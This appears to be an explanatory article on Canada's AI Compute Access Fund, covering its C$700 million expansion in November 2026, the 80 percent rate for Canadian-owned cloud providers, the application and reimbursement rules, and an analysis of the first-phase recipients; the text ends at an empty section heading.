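# Canada's AI Compute Access Fund: the C$700 million expansion of November 2026 and its preference for Canadian-owned cloud providers

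## What did Canada announce in November 2026?

On 26 November 2026, in Toronto, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, announced another C$700 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, a federal programme that pays part of what small and medium-sized companies spend on computing power for AI. The expansion raises the fund from its original C$300 million to C$1 billion. The fund will now pay up to 80 percent of a company's eligible costs at a "sovereign" provider, which must be Canadian-owned and meet other requirements, and up to 50 percent at the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. The first call for proposals on these terms invites health and life sciences projects. Solomon also announced more than C$52 million for 45 companies that had applied earlier.

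At the higher rate, a company pays 20 cents of each dollar in costs (Riehl, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*). It used to pay 33 cents at a Canadian provider.

*Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the $52 million comes from the fund's first phase, the original $300 million, rather than the new $700 million. Companies had to apply for the first phase by 31 July 2025. The government has committed more than $118 million of the $300 million to 89 companies, including 44 that Solomon named in May 2026. It opened the competition for the $700 million on 26 November and awarded none of that money that day.

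### Compute, and why small companies rent it

In AI, "compute" means processing power. When the Government of Canada (2025) introduced the fund in March 2025, it used the word for both the chips and the data centres that house them.

A company with an AI product needs compute to train a model and then to run it for customers, which is called inference. During training, engineers run a large set of examples through the model, such as several hundred thousand heart scans, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its answers slightly more accurate. This can keep hundreds of chips busy for weeks. During inference, the finished model processes one scan at a time. Each run costs very little, but the runs continue as long as customers use the product, and the company's compute bill rises as it gains more customers.

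Most of this work needs specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and become outdated within a few years. A start-up that needs three hundred of them for six weeks is better off renting them from a cloud provider, even if it could afford to buy them. Cloud providers fill data centres with chips and sell time on them over the internet, by the hour or under longer contracts. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American.

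Companies that rent compute avoid buying the hardware but still pay heavily, and they have to pay for training long before they have a product to sell. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that runs the fund, describes compute on its programme page, *AI Compute Access Fund*, as the costliest component in turning AI research into products. The Government of Canada (2026), in its release on the May awards, called the cost "a major barrier to growth". Price may not be the only problem. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, described smaller AI start-ups losing out in the race for compute. A subsidy lowers the price for the company that gets it, but does not by itself add chips to a market that is short of them.

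### From Budget 2024 to "AI for All"

The fund dates from the 2024 federal budget, which set aside $2 billion for AI compute, spread over five years from 2024–25 according to the OECD's database entry on the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). In December 2024 François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the strategy and divided the money three ways. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) lists up to $700 million for new or larger data centres, through a competition called the AI Compute Challenge; up to $1 billion for public computing; and up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund. The public computing money includes $705 million for a supercomputer and $200 million for improving existing public machines, according to Lexpert's *Federal government launches AI compute access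 fund to support small businesses*. Applications to build the supercomputer opened only in April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

That delay helps explain the fund's purpose. Data centres and supercomputers take years to build, while a company with a subsidy can rent chips the same week. When the Government of Canada (2025) opened applications in June 2025, it presented the fund as a way to meet businesses' near-term needs while private investors built capacity in Canada.

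Sources date the fund's launch to December 2024, March 2025 or June 2025, each marking a different step. According to ISED, the government announced the fund on 5 December 2024 as part of the wider strategy. Champagne launched it as a separate programme on 7 March 2025, the date Riehl uses. Companies could not apply until 25 June 2025, just over five weeks before the deadline. Some of the confusion comes from the wording used at the time. BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment* (2025) has a headline from March, and the editors added a note in June to say that applications had begun.

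On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government released a new national AI strategy, "AI for All". In the strategy document, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government promised small and medium-sized companies "an additional $700 million in affordable sovereign compute" through an expansion of the fund. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026), in *Canada's new AI strategy includes $500M fund to back key firms*, had reported the figure a day earlier from a copy of the strategy, and noted that demand for the fund's first phase had exceeded what it could meet. The November announcement concerned the same $700 million, not new funding. It put the promise into effect nearly six months later by setting the rates and opening the first call.

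The government loosened the terms after June, when it promised sovereign compute without qualification. Under the November terms, companies can also use the subsidy with foreign-owned providers in Canada, at the lower rate.

The first call's focus on health closely follows the June strategy. ISED put health and life sciences first among five priority sectors. The government also chose health for the first of its planned "AI missions", with $200 million, and for its first project to open public data to AI developers. Companies have until 4 January 2027 to apply to the call, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

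### The government's reasons

The official release is titled *Government of Canada boosts the AI Compute Access Fund with $700 million expansion*. In the accompanying statement, which Riehl quotes, Solomon said Canadian companies are developing AI that can detect disease earlier, improve access to home care and keep critical networks running. Solomon added that steering more companies to Canadian compute providers would help create "the demand that supports investment in infrastructure owned, operated, and governed in Canada". Stan, reporting on the release, also says the higher rate is meant to create demand for local providers.

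The second phase favours Canadian services more strongly than the first, widening the gap between the rates for Canadian and non-Canadian services from about 17 percentage points to 30. The first phase paid two-thirds of the cost of Canadian services and half the cost of non-Canadian ones, but ISED's objectives also included using "a diverse range of external compute suppliers" so that companies could stay competitive. The programme was meant as a stopgap for the lack of a Canadian compute industry and has become a way to build one.

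The government explained its reasons for this more fully in the June strategy, where it wrote that most small and medium-sized Canadian companies have no affordable domestic option and so train and run their models on foreign clouds. As a result, their money leaves the country, and their most sensitive data and intellectual property end up outside Canadian jurisdiction. The government also wanted the infrastructure to be free of platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Solomon summarised the argument for the November event as "Canadian ideas need Canadian computing power". Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, took this to mean that the country's best AI work should not depend on foreign infrastructure.

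Helping companies with their bills and building up Canadian providers are compatible aims, but they draw on the same budget. If every company claimed the full 80 percent, $700 million would support $875 million of compute purchases. At 50 percent, it would support $1.4 billion. The more successfully the government steers companies to sovereign providers, the less computing the fund helps to buy, unless those providers charge much less. It may be worth buying less computing to build a domestic industry, but the case is weak if the providers would have built the same capacity anyway. Spread over several years, $875 million is also small compared with the tens of billions in investment that the June strategy associates with its large data-centre partnerships.

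### Three different sums of $700 million

Two other federal programmes also have a C$700 million figure, so headlines about Canadian AI funding are easy to misread. One is the AI Compute Challenge from the 2024 strategy. ISED's *AI Compute Challenge* describes federal investments of up to $700 million in domestic data centres, so that money goes to those who build capacity rather than the companies that rent it.

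The other is the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which the federal regional development agencies run. It helps firms adopt AI in their operations or bring AI products to market. The government promised it $500 million more in the June strategy. EconoTimes' *Canada Opens Prairie Access to Expanded C$700 Million AI Program* (2026) reported that it had become a $700 million programme by October 2026. The increase matches the $500 million that Solomon announced on 15 October, according to MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026). Hemmadi and McIntyre report that the regional awards are repayable and range from $125,000 to $5 million each. The compute fund takes projects with compute costs of $100,000 to $5 million, so even project size does little to distinguish the two programmes.

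| Programme | Origin of the $700 million | Who receives it | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund, second phase | "AI for All", June 2026; opened November 2026 | Small and medium-sized companies building AI products | Renting compute from cloud providers |
| AI Compute Challenge | Budget 2024, as part of the $2 billion | Builders of data centres in Canada | New or larger AI data centres |
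| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | An earlier $200 million plus $500 million from "AI for All" | Companies and organisations, through regional agencies | Adopting AI and selling AI products |

### Is the money new, and when will it flow?

The strategy calls the $700 million "additional". Hemmadi and McIntyre call it "new funding", and CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) counts it in the $2.3 billion-plus total of new spending. But Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes the package as a whole as a mixture of new and already-announced measures.

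Another passage in the strategy is better evidence than any of these labels. In it, the government committed to continue delivering "more than $2 billion in existing investments" in Canadian compute, separately from the fund's expansion. If the $700 million had come from the 2024 funding, the older commitments would have had to shrink by about a third, and nothing in the strategy suggests that they did.

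Recent history gives some reason for caution about whether the $700 million is new money. In Budget 2025 the government committed nearly $926 million to public AI infrastructure, but $800 million of it came from the 2024 compute strategy, as BetaKit reported in *Minister Solomon: Canada's AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026*. Only about $126 million was new. The $700 million looks different because it comes on top of the 2024 money, but the government could call it "additional" and still be cutting something else to pay for it. The budget of 5 November 2026, three weeks before the announcement, drew attention for another compute measure, a proposal to back 500 megawatts of domestic capacity. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology strategy* (2026) focused on that proposal.

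Faisal gives the programme's end date as 31 March 2030, the last day of a federal fiscal year. The strategy gives no yearly amounts, but $700 million spread evenly over the three years and four months from the announcement is about $210 million a year. ISED committed $118 million in the sixteen months after the first call closed, or under $90 million a year. It would have to commit money more than twice as fast to match that pace, and faster still to also commit the roughly $180 million of first-phase money that has no recipient yet.

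The end date may also shorten projects for the companies now applying. First-phase projects could run for up to three years. If the same limit applies, a company that wants the full term would have to start by the end of March 2027, less than three months after the health call closes. After the first call's deadline, more than nine months passed before any awards were announced. At that pace, the health and life sciences companies would learn the result in the autumn of 2027, about two and a half years before the funding ends.

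## How does a company get money from the fund?

A company applies in two stages, signs an agreement with ISED, pays its cloud provider and then claims part of the money back from ISED. It therefore needs enough cash to run its project before any subsidy arrives.

ISED's *Program Guide* of 24 June 2025, which covers the first phase, has the most detailed rules. Reports on the November 2026 announcement confirm the main conditions for the second phase but give no details on which costs a company can claim or how quickly ISED pays. ISED may change the first-phase rules on those points.

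| Rule | Status for the second phase |
|---|---|
| Canadian incorporation, fewer than 500 employees, revenue or Series A financing, a commercialisation plan | Confirmed |
| Compute costs of $100,000 to $5 million per project | Confirmed |
| Statement of interest first, full proposal by invitation | Confirmed |
| Compute contract in place when the company applies | Reported, but looser in the first phase |
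| For-profit status and a research team in Canada | June 2025 guide only |
| Lists of eligible and ineligible costs | June 2025 guide only |
| Three forms of support, and the limit on combining government money | June 2025 guide only |
| Quarterly claims, with a 30-business-day target for reviewing them | June 2025 guide only |

### Who can apply

Suppose a company in Halifax sells software that checks scans for signs of heart disease. It has 40 employees and expects to buy $1.2 million of compute from a sovereign provider over 12 months to train a new version of the software and run the current one.

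Riehl reports that, in the second phase, a company must meet the size limit, be incorporated in Canada and have a plan for bringing its AI product to market. It also needs either revenue or a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capital firms. These conditions exclude a start-up with a prototype and a little seed money but no customers, which may be the kind of company that finds compute hardest to afford.

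In the first phase, ISED also required applicants to be for-profit, to have a research and development team in Canada and to carry out the project there. It did not require them to be Canadian-owned, so a foreign firm's small Canadian subsidiary could have met the criteria, although every applicant had to list its directors and where they live. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the new ownership test, which applies to the cloud provider, not the company that receives the subsidy.

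The for-profit rule kept universities and public hospitals from applying to the health call on their own. They could work with a company on its project, but only the company was accountable to ISED for the results. ISED made one exception to the incorporation rule. An unincorporated for-profit business could apply if Indigenous people or organisations owned and controlled at least 51 percent of it and it showed a clear and direct benefit to Indigenous communities.

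### The health and life sciences call

Faisal says the only second-phase call open so far covers AI meant to support research, patient outcomes or the performance of the health system, and mentions later calls for other sectors. The heart-scan company clearly fits this call, but a company that makes AI for farms will have to wait for a later one. ISED has given no dates for the later calls.

According to Faisal, statements of interest are due by 17 December 2026. Only companies that ISED then invites can submit a full proposal, which is due by 4 January.

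The statement of interest is a short screening form. In the first phase, companies used it to confirm that they were eligible, estimate their yearly compute costs and summarise the project. ISED aimed to reply within five business days. If it meets the same target this time, a company that files on 17 December could hear back as late as 24 December and have four or five working days left to finish the full application. Applicants would be wise to start writing the proposal before they receive an invitation.

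### The full application

ISED's *Application Guide* for the first phase required five documents: a list of directors, the two most recent annual financial statements, a project budget, a commercialisation plan and a copy of the compute contract. Applicants also had to describe their competitors, how close the product was to market, what could go wrong and any human checks on the model's mistakes, such as a cardiologist reviewing each scan that the software marks as abnormal. A company could hire a consultant to help with the application, but not for a fee that depended on winning the money.

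The compute contract is the least clear of these requirements. Riehl reports that second-phase applicants need an existing compute agreement, whereas first-phase applicants could still be negotiating one. Even in the first phase, the deadline for producing the contract was unclear, because ISED asked for a copy before the final assessment in one part of the application guide and before the company signed its agreement with the department in another. Riehl may be describing a stricter rule or just summarizing the old one. A company without a signed contract may want to ask ISED before 17 December.

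Signing a cloud contract early can be expensive. In the first phase, companies could normally claim only the costs they incurred after signing the agreement with ISED. If the Halifax company signs a cloud contract in December that starts immediately, it will pay $100,000 a month while it waits for a decision, and would lose $80,000 in subsidy for each of those months. ISED could make case-by-case exceptions for costs incurred between the approval of a proposal and the signing of the agreement. A contract that starts when the award comes through would avoid the problem, if the provider is willing to reserve the chips and hold the price.

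### How ISED chooses

ISED awards the money through a competition, so an eligible company with a sound project can still be turned down. In the first phase, it judged proposals on their market potential, the company's management and finances, the readiness of the technology, the benefits to Canada and the fit with government priorities. It could run a credit check and bring in outside experts. Applicants also needed a plan for protecting the intellectual property the project produced so that Canada would benefit, though ISED claimed no ownership of it.

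Besides merit, ISED wanted a balanced set of recipients across regions, company sizes, owners and levels of risk. The Halifax company might gain from being in Nova Scotia if most of the strong proposals came from Toronto and Montreal. It would be hard to tell whether location had made a difference, because ISED gave unsuccessful applicants no detailed feedback.

ISED looked for financial statements showing that a company could sustain itself. This makes sense because the programme pays in arrears, and a recipient that runs out of money halfway through will not finish its product. But the companies best able to pass this test are also the most likely to buy the compute without a subsidy. If they would have, the subsidy improves their finances without adding much to AI development in Canada.

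ISED aimed to decide on applications within 60 to 90 business days after a call closed. For the health call, that would mean a decision between the end of March and the middle of May 2027. In the first phase, the Government of Canada announced the first awards about five months after the target period had ended, although ISED may have told the companies earlier.

### Grant or loan?

In the first phase, ISED offered three forms of support and chose among them while assessing each proposal, so the fund's "up to 80 percent" is not necessarily a grant.

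A company with a non-repayable contribution keeps the money. ISED considered this form for projects with strong benefits to Canada, a close fit with the fund's objectives and an acceptable level of risk. It expected applicants to describe measurable benefits. The Halifax company might estimate how many heart attacks its software could help prevent, or how many hours it would save specialists.

A repayable contribution is in effect a loan. ISED could offer one when a proposal was good enough to fund but did not show strong benefits to Canada. The Halifax company would receive $960,000 towards its $1.2 million bill and later repay the full $960,000 on a schedule set in its agreement. Riehl's "20 cents on the dollar" would then describe only what the company pays at first. The company would still benefit from paying later and from any saving on interest compared with a bank loan.

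With a conditionally repayable contribution, ISED could waive some of the repayment if the company reached agreed milestones, which was possible even if its product failed commercially. ISED's examples included registering significant intellectual property in Canada, bringing a product to market without earning revenue from it, and maintaining the project's public benefits even if the product never reached the market.

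The applicant could not choose or negotiate the form of funding. It had 30 business days to accept the offer and could not add new benefits to its proposal once the offer arrived to win better terms. A company that expects a grant but is offered a loan has to decide whether the project still makes sense. The benefits section is one of the most important parts of the application because the difference between a grant and a loan is $960,000 for the Halifax company.

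### Project size and other government money

The range of $100,000 to $5 million applies to a project's eligible compute costs, not the size of the award. A company can therefore receive at most $4 million if it uses a sovereign provider, or $2.5 million if it uses a foreign-owned Canadian provider. A company with a larger compute bill could still apply in the first phase, but ISED would consider only the costs within the range. Over a three-year project, $5 million comes to about $1.7 million a year.

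Companies can combine the fund with other public money, up to a limit. In the first phase, support from all levels of government could not exceed 100 percent of eligible costs, and applicants had to disclose every source, including rebates and forgivable loans. If that rule still holds, Nova Scotia could contribute up to $240,000, the rest of the Halifax company's bill, and the company would pay nothing.

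### What a company can claim

First-phase recipients could claim payments under contracts with compute providers for training a model, running it for customers or adapting an existing one. Eligible costs did not include salaries or chip purchases. ISED separated eligible cloud costs from ineligible ones as follows.

| Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|
| Core compute | Data transfer fees |
| Storage | Support or service plans |
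| Compute-specific licences | Federal and provincial sales taxes |
| AI and machine-learning processing | Legal fees |
| Operational monitoring | Interest, late fees, fines and penalties |
| Compute-specific security requirements | Prepayment for services after the agreement ends |

The exclusions make the real subsidy slightly smaller than the advertised rate. Medical scans are large files, and cloud providers often charge customers to move data out. If transfer fees and a support plan added $50,000 to the Halifax company's $1.2 million of eligible costs, the fund would cover just under 77 percent of the total. A company leaving an American cloud for a Canadian one would also have to pay to move its data.

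ISED also barred companies from claiming for compute that they or their subsidiaries supply. Without that rule, a cloud provider with an AI product could bill itself and collect the subsidy.

### How much cash the company needs

Suppose ISED approves the Halifax company in spring 2027 for a non-repayable contribution at the full 80 percent, and the company starts using its compute on 1 July. It pays its provider $100,000 at the end of each month. If the first-phase rules still apply, it can claim up to four times a year, and ISED aims to review each claim within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The table assumes that ISED meets this target and pays immediately afterwards.

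| Date | Paid to provider so far | Received from ISED so far | Company's own cash in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2027 (first claim) | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| End of October 2027 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Mid-November 2027 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| End of January 2028 | $700,000 | $240,000 | $460,000 |
| Mid-February 2028 | $700,000 | $480,000 | $220,000 |
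| End of April 2028 | $1,000,000 | $480,000 | $520,000 |
| Mid-May 2028 | $1,000,000 | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| End of June 2028 (last claim) | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $480,000 |
| Mid-August 2028 | $1,200,000 | $960,000 | $240,000 |

The company's final share is $240,000, but at the end of April 2028 it is $520,000 out of pocket. Of that, $200,000 is its own share of the spending so far. The other $320,000 is ISED's share of the previous four months' costs, which ISED will owe once the company has claimed them and ISED has approved them. If the company used a foreign-owned Canadian provider, at the 50 percent rate, the same bill would leave it $750,000 out of pocket at the peak.

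If ISED took 60 business days to review each claim, the peak would rise to $620,000. ISED put incomplete claims on hold until the company supplied what was missing, so one missing invoice could cause a similar delay.

Spending on AI is also rarely this even. A company might do most of its training at the start and then pay much less to run the finished model. If the Halifax company spent half of the $1.2 million in the first three months, it would have paid about $667,000 by the end of October, before receiving anything. Some cloud providers offer discounts for paying a year in advance, but a company that took one could need the whole $1.2 million on the first day.

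ISED also divided each first-phase award by federal fiscal year, which ends in March, and required recipients to keep to the yearly amounts. The Halifax company would plan for $720,000 of support up to March 2028 and $240,000 after that. If a training run slipped from March to April 2028, its cost would fall in a year with a smaller allocation, and the company would need ISED's agreement to move the funding to that year.

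A company with $5 million in the bank can cover these costs, but one with only a few months of cash left would probably have to borrow against the expected reimbursements. Under the first-phase rules, it could not claim the interest on that loan.

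## Who has received the money so far?

ISED has announced two rounds of awards, both from the first phase. Together they use about 39 percent of the original $300 million.

| Announced | Companies | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2026 | 44 | $66 million | $1.5 million |
| 26 November 2026 | 45 | More than $52 million | About $1.16 million |
| Both rounds | 89 | More than $118 million | About $1.33 million |

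The May round is easier to examine. ISED's *Grants and Contributions* entries in a federal database list the value and dates of each agreement, with a short description of the project. ProposalForge, a website that tracks government funding, breaks down the 44 May awards by province and lists the 25 largest. Its rounded figures match ISED's for Spare, Discovery Loft and Variational AI, three of the largest recipients.

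### What the companies are building

All eight companies in this table were funded in the May round. ISED does not divide the awards between training and inference, so the third column is an estimate based on the project descriptions.

| Company | Product | Likely main use of compute | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | Public transit routing, phone bookings and vehicle maintenance | Running models for transit agencies | $3,350,000 |
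| Discovery Loft | Automated vehicle inspections | Running models on each inspection | $3,209,172 |
| Variational AI | Drug discovery | Training and running a large model | $3,117,381 |
| Swift Medical | Detecting infections and predicting how wounds heal | Training and running medical models | About $3.1 million |
| CharliAI | Automated financial analysis | Running models on financial data | About $3.0 million |
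| Foqus Technologies | Faster MRI scans | Training new versions of its software | About $837,000 |
| OneCup AI | A platform for training AI in regulated sectors | Training models for customers | $663,907 |
| Mycroft | Automated cybersecurity for software companies | Running AI agents | $553,465 |

Spare, a Vancouver company, received the most that ISED offered any company in the first phase. Transit agencies use its software to assign passengers to vehicles and reduce the distance vehicles drive empty. According to Spare (2026), the subsidy will help it expand this service, an AI voice system that takes bookings by phone, and a tool that predicts when vehicles will need repairs. Every call and route change takes computing, so Spare's computing bill grows with the number of passengers. The company already supplies transit services in about 250 cities worldwide.

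Variational AI's costs probably follow a different pattern, with much of the spending coming early. ISED says the company's project aims to speed up drug discovery for several diseases using Enki, its generative foundation model. Developers train a foundation model on a large body of data before adapting it to many tasks. Mycroft's software consists of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. An agent may run a model dozens of times to investigate one security alert, which makes inference expensive even for a small company.

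BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) also names SenseNet, which uses AI to detect wildfires. No wildfire project appears among the 25 largest awards, so SenseNet probably received less than $733,000.

From the November group, Riehl names three companies but gives no individual amounts:

- Solink, in Ottawa, sells surveillance technology to shops and other businesses. It also has a $1 million award from the federal development agency for southern Ontario. FedDev Ontario's *Grants and Contributions* entry gives the purpose as refining AI models, improving hardware and expanding automated detection. Cameras record all day, so software that analyses the footage has a lot of data to process.
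- myStoria, in Kitchener, runs a virtual health-care platform. National Research Council Canada's *Grants and Contributions* entry for the company concerns a separate programme that helps small firms build AI into their products. myStoria may now need compute to run those features for patients.
- Ultimarii, in Calgary, makes AI for regulatory work. Its main cost is probably running language models on long applications and rulings.

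Federal departments must disclose contributions of $25,000 or more within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which they sign them. The amounts of any agreements signed between October and December 2026 should therefore be public by the end of January 2027.

Some of these companies could probably have paid for their own compute. Solink has raised more than US$100 million and Ultimarii $13 million, according to the headlines of earlier BetaKit stories that Riehl links to. Even the maximum first-phase award would add little to Solink's funding. The subsidy may still have led Solink to train a larger model or choose a Canadian provider, but a list of recipients doesn't show whether it did. ISED would need to know what each company had planned to buy without the money.

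### Large and small awards

In the May round, 14 companies received 64 percent of the money, according to ProposalForge's figures. They received about $2.6 million or more each, for a total of $42.3 million. The 22 smallest awards, half of all awards, add up to about $10 million. The median award was about $950,000, and the average was $1.5 million.

This is partly because ISED pays a share of what a company plans to spend on compute. A company with a $5 million plan can get ten times as much as one with a $500,000 plan, even if the smaller project is just as good. The smaller company may also need the help more.

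### Provinces

| Province | Companies | Total | Share of May awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 21 | $27.3 million | 41% |
| British Columbia | 8 | $16.4 million | 25% |
| Quebec | 4 | $8.2 million | 12% |
| Saskatchewan | 2 | $5.7 million | 9% |
| New Brunswick | 1 | $2.5 million | 4% |
| Alberta | 3 | $2.0 million | 3% |
| Manitoba | 1 | $1.8 million | 3% |
| Nova Scotia | 3 | $1.6 million | 2% |
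| Newfoundland and Labrador | 1 | $0.7 million | 1% |

These totals come from ProposalForge. The Government of Canada reports $16.8 million for eight projects in British Columbia, about $400,000 more than ProposalForge does for the same number. A later change to an agreement could explain the difference.

Ontario's share of the money is close to its share of Canada's population. British Columbia did much better than its population would suggest, with an average award of about $2 million against $1.3 million in Ontario. Quebec has more than a fifth of the population and one of the country's main centres of AI research, Montreal, but its companies received only 12 percent of the money. They may have applied less often, asked for less or been rejected more often. Without the number of applications from each province, it is impossible to tell whether ISED's selection contributed to this.

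Totals for the smaller provinces depend on one or two companies. All of New Brunswick's money went to Fiddlehead Technology, which is testing a system that screens freight for contraband. Prince Edward Island and the three territories had no recipients in this round. Only three companies have been named for the November awards, too few for a similar breakdown by province.

### Sectors

The industry codes in ISED's disclosures are a poor guide to what the companies do. ISED files Mycroft's cybersecurity project under the code for finance and insurance, and Variational AI's drug discovery under a miscellaneous category for "other services". The next table therefore groups the 25 largest May awards by project description. These awards total $58.4 million, or 88 percent of the round.

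| Field | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | 6 | $13.0 million |
| Business, retail and financial software | 5 | $12.6 million |
| Transport, vehicles and freight | 3 | $9.1 million |
| Mapping, satellite imagery and farming | 3 | $8.3 million |
| Video, media and games | 4 | $5.4 million |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | $5.3 million |
| Engineering design and energy | 2 | $4.6 million |

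Some companies could fit in more than one group, such as Super GeoAI, which sells mapping software to farmers. But health is already the largest group, and ISED has yet to award anything from the second phase's health call. The biggest recipient in health is Myant, with about $3.4 million to analyse heart data from sensors in clothing.

Business software comes a close second. Vendasta received about $3.0 million for "AI employees" that help small businesses deal with customers, and Tulip about $2.6 million for retail software. Such products may well succeed commercially, but their public benefits are less obvious than those of a new drug or earlier wildfire detection. ISED could make awards of this kind repayable, and in its disclosures it calls every agreement a "contribution" whether or not the company must repay the money. The $118 million may therefore include substantial lending.

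### Did demand exceed the money?

Solomon said in May that the fund was "oversubscribed", BetaKit reported. Riehl writes that demand "vastly exceeded" the $300 million. ISED's programme page refers more cautiously to "a high degree of interest", and the Government of Canada's May release mentioned "numerous applications". None of these statements includes the number of applicants or the total amount they requested.

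The claim is plausible, because relatively few applications could have used up the budget. At the average award so far, $300 million would support about 225 companies. If every applicant had asked for the maximum of $3.35 million, 90 would have been enough.

Sixteen months after the deadline, about $182 million of the first-phase money had no announced recipient. ISED may have been slow. According to the May release, more offers would follow as staff finished their assessments. Many applicants may also have been ineligible or had weak proposals, and some may have turned down a loan or run out of time.

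If good applications are still waiting, ISED needs to process them faster, and the extra $700 million will not help until it does. If most of the remaining applications were weak, ISED will have to attract better ones to spend the second phase's larger budget well. ISED could show which explanation is closer to the truth, without naming any company, by publishing the number of eligible applications and the total they requested.

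### How long companies waited

Under ISED's target of 60 to 90 business days, companies should have heard between late October and mid-December 2025.

| Step | Date | Business days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ISED's target for decisions | Late October to mid-December 2025 | 60 to 90 |
| Mycroft's agreement begins | 13 March 2026 | About 150 |
| Spare's agreement begins | 8 April 2026 | About 170 |
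| First public announcement | 12 May 2026 | About 190 |
| Second public announcement | 26 November 2026 | About 330 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ISED, because the target covers only the decision, and a company then needs time to negotiate its agreement. Mycroft could have been approved in December and signed in March. But ISED had not finished choosing projects by spring. On 23 April 2026, the minister's office received a briefing note, *Update on AI Compute Access Fund Project Selection* (2026), in which ISED asked Solomon for a decision. About 180 business days had passed since the deadline, twice the upper end of the target.

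The companies announced in November waited longest, although ISED may have told some of them the result privately months earlier. A start-up that applied in July 2025 had to estimate how much compute it would need and what it would cost, and that estimate was 16 months old by the time of the announcement. The company may since have changed its product, switched to a cheaper model or found another way to pay for the work.

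ISED may have made waiting for an agreement less expensive for some recipients by using its power to accept costs from before the agreement began. Spare's agreement starts in April 2026, but ISED lists the fiscal year that ended on 31 March among the years the agreement covers.

### The terms for the November group

Stan reported that the money for the 45 companies named in November comes from the first phase, so they should get two-thirds of the cost of Canadian services rather than the new 80 percent. On a $1.2 million bill from a Canadian provider, a first-phase company would get $800,000, while a successful applicant to the health call could get $960,000 if the provider counts as sovereign.

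The November companies also have less time to use the money. Under the June 2025 guide, ISED would stop paying for non-Canadian compute on 31 March 2027 and end all support for first-phase projects on 31 March 2028. Variational AI, whose agreement began in late March 2026, has two years for its project. A company whose agreement began at the time of the November announcement would have 16 months, with support for a non-Canadian cloud for only the first four. ISED said it might update the guide, so it could have extended these dates.

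The shorter period may partly explain why the average award was lower in November. A company that spends $100,000 a month can claim for $2.4 million of compute over two years but only $1.6 million over 16 months. ISED may also have assessed the larger projects first.

### Which providers the companies use

Neither ISED's disclosures nor Spare's announcement names the cloud providers. According to BetaKit, Solomon said in May that three large data centres in British Columbia would not supply the 44 projects, although the government hoped that companies would use such facilities as they opened. The government had announced a partnership with Telus, the Canadian telecommunications company, on those centres a day earlier.

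A few project descriptions hint at where recipients get their computing power. ISED writes that Discovery Loft uses "domestic compute", and ProposalForge lists the same phrase for Moonlite Media, which makes a content platform. Petal, a health-care software company, promises Canadian hosting.

The award sizes are better evidence of where companies planned to buy compute. A company could claim for at most $5 million of compute, so one that used only non-Canadian services could receive no more than $2.5 million. The 14 companies awarded about $2.6 million or more must therefore have planned to buy some Canadian compute. Spare could receive $3.35 million only by spending the full $5 million on Canadian compute, and Variational AI would have to spend at least about $3.6 million on it.

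This method doesn't work for smaller awards. Mycroft's $553,465 could be two-thirds of about $830,000 spent on Canadian services or half of $1.1 million spent elsewhere. The large awards are also an unrepresentative sample, because only projects that use Canadian compute can receive awards that large. Even so, projects with some Canadian compute account for at least 64 percent of the May money, which suggests that many companies were willing to use Canadian services before the government raised the rate to 80 percent.

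When the first phase opened, ISED advertised extra support for companies using "Canada-based cloud providers", which were not necessarily Canadian-owned. Some of the money may have gone to American companies with data centres in Canada, but it is unclear from the awards how much.

### Payments and results

ISED has probably paid out only a small part of the $118 million it has committed. Companies claim their costs back after each quarter, and most of the May agreements with known dates began in late March or early April 2026. If all 44 companies had started then and spent evenly over two years, ISED's share would have been about $16.5 million by the end of September, or about 14 percent of the total for both rounds. If reviewing the claims took six weeks, ISED could have paid that amount by mid-November. The real figure could be lower if companies started slowly, or higher if they did most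 of their training early.

It is too early for most results. In its June announcement, less than three months after its agreement began, Spare described what the subsidy would help it do. ISED holds regular check-ins with recipients and requires a summary report at the end of each project. Spare's agreement runs until November 2027, and those of Discovery Loft, Variational AI, OneCup AI and Mycroft run until March 2028.

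Measuring success may be difficult even then. ISED's disclosures have a field for expected results, and ISED entered the same sentence there for Spare's transit software, OneCup AI's training platform and Mycroft's security agents. It wrote that the project would accelerate Canadian AI innovation and support a diverse range of compute suppliers, but set no target for sales, jobs, patents or passengers. The contribution agreements may include more specific goals, but unless ISED publishes them, outsiders will not be able to judge whether a project met them.

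## Which providers qualify for the 80 percent rate?

A provider qualifies if it is a Canadian company under Canadian ownership and control, runs its computing infrastructure in Canada and keeps customers' data there. Telus and Bell, the large telecom companies, should qualify. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not, no matter how many data centres they build in Canada, so their customers can get at most 50 percent. Other providers have foreign investors, a head office abroad or a foreign supplier, and ISED's rules don't make clear whether many of them qualify.

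### From location to ownership

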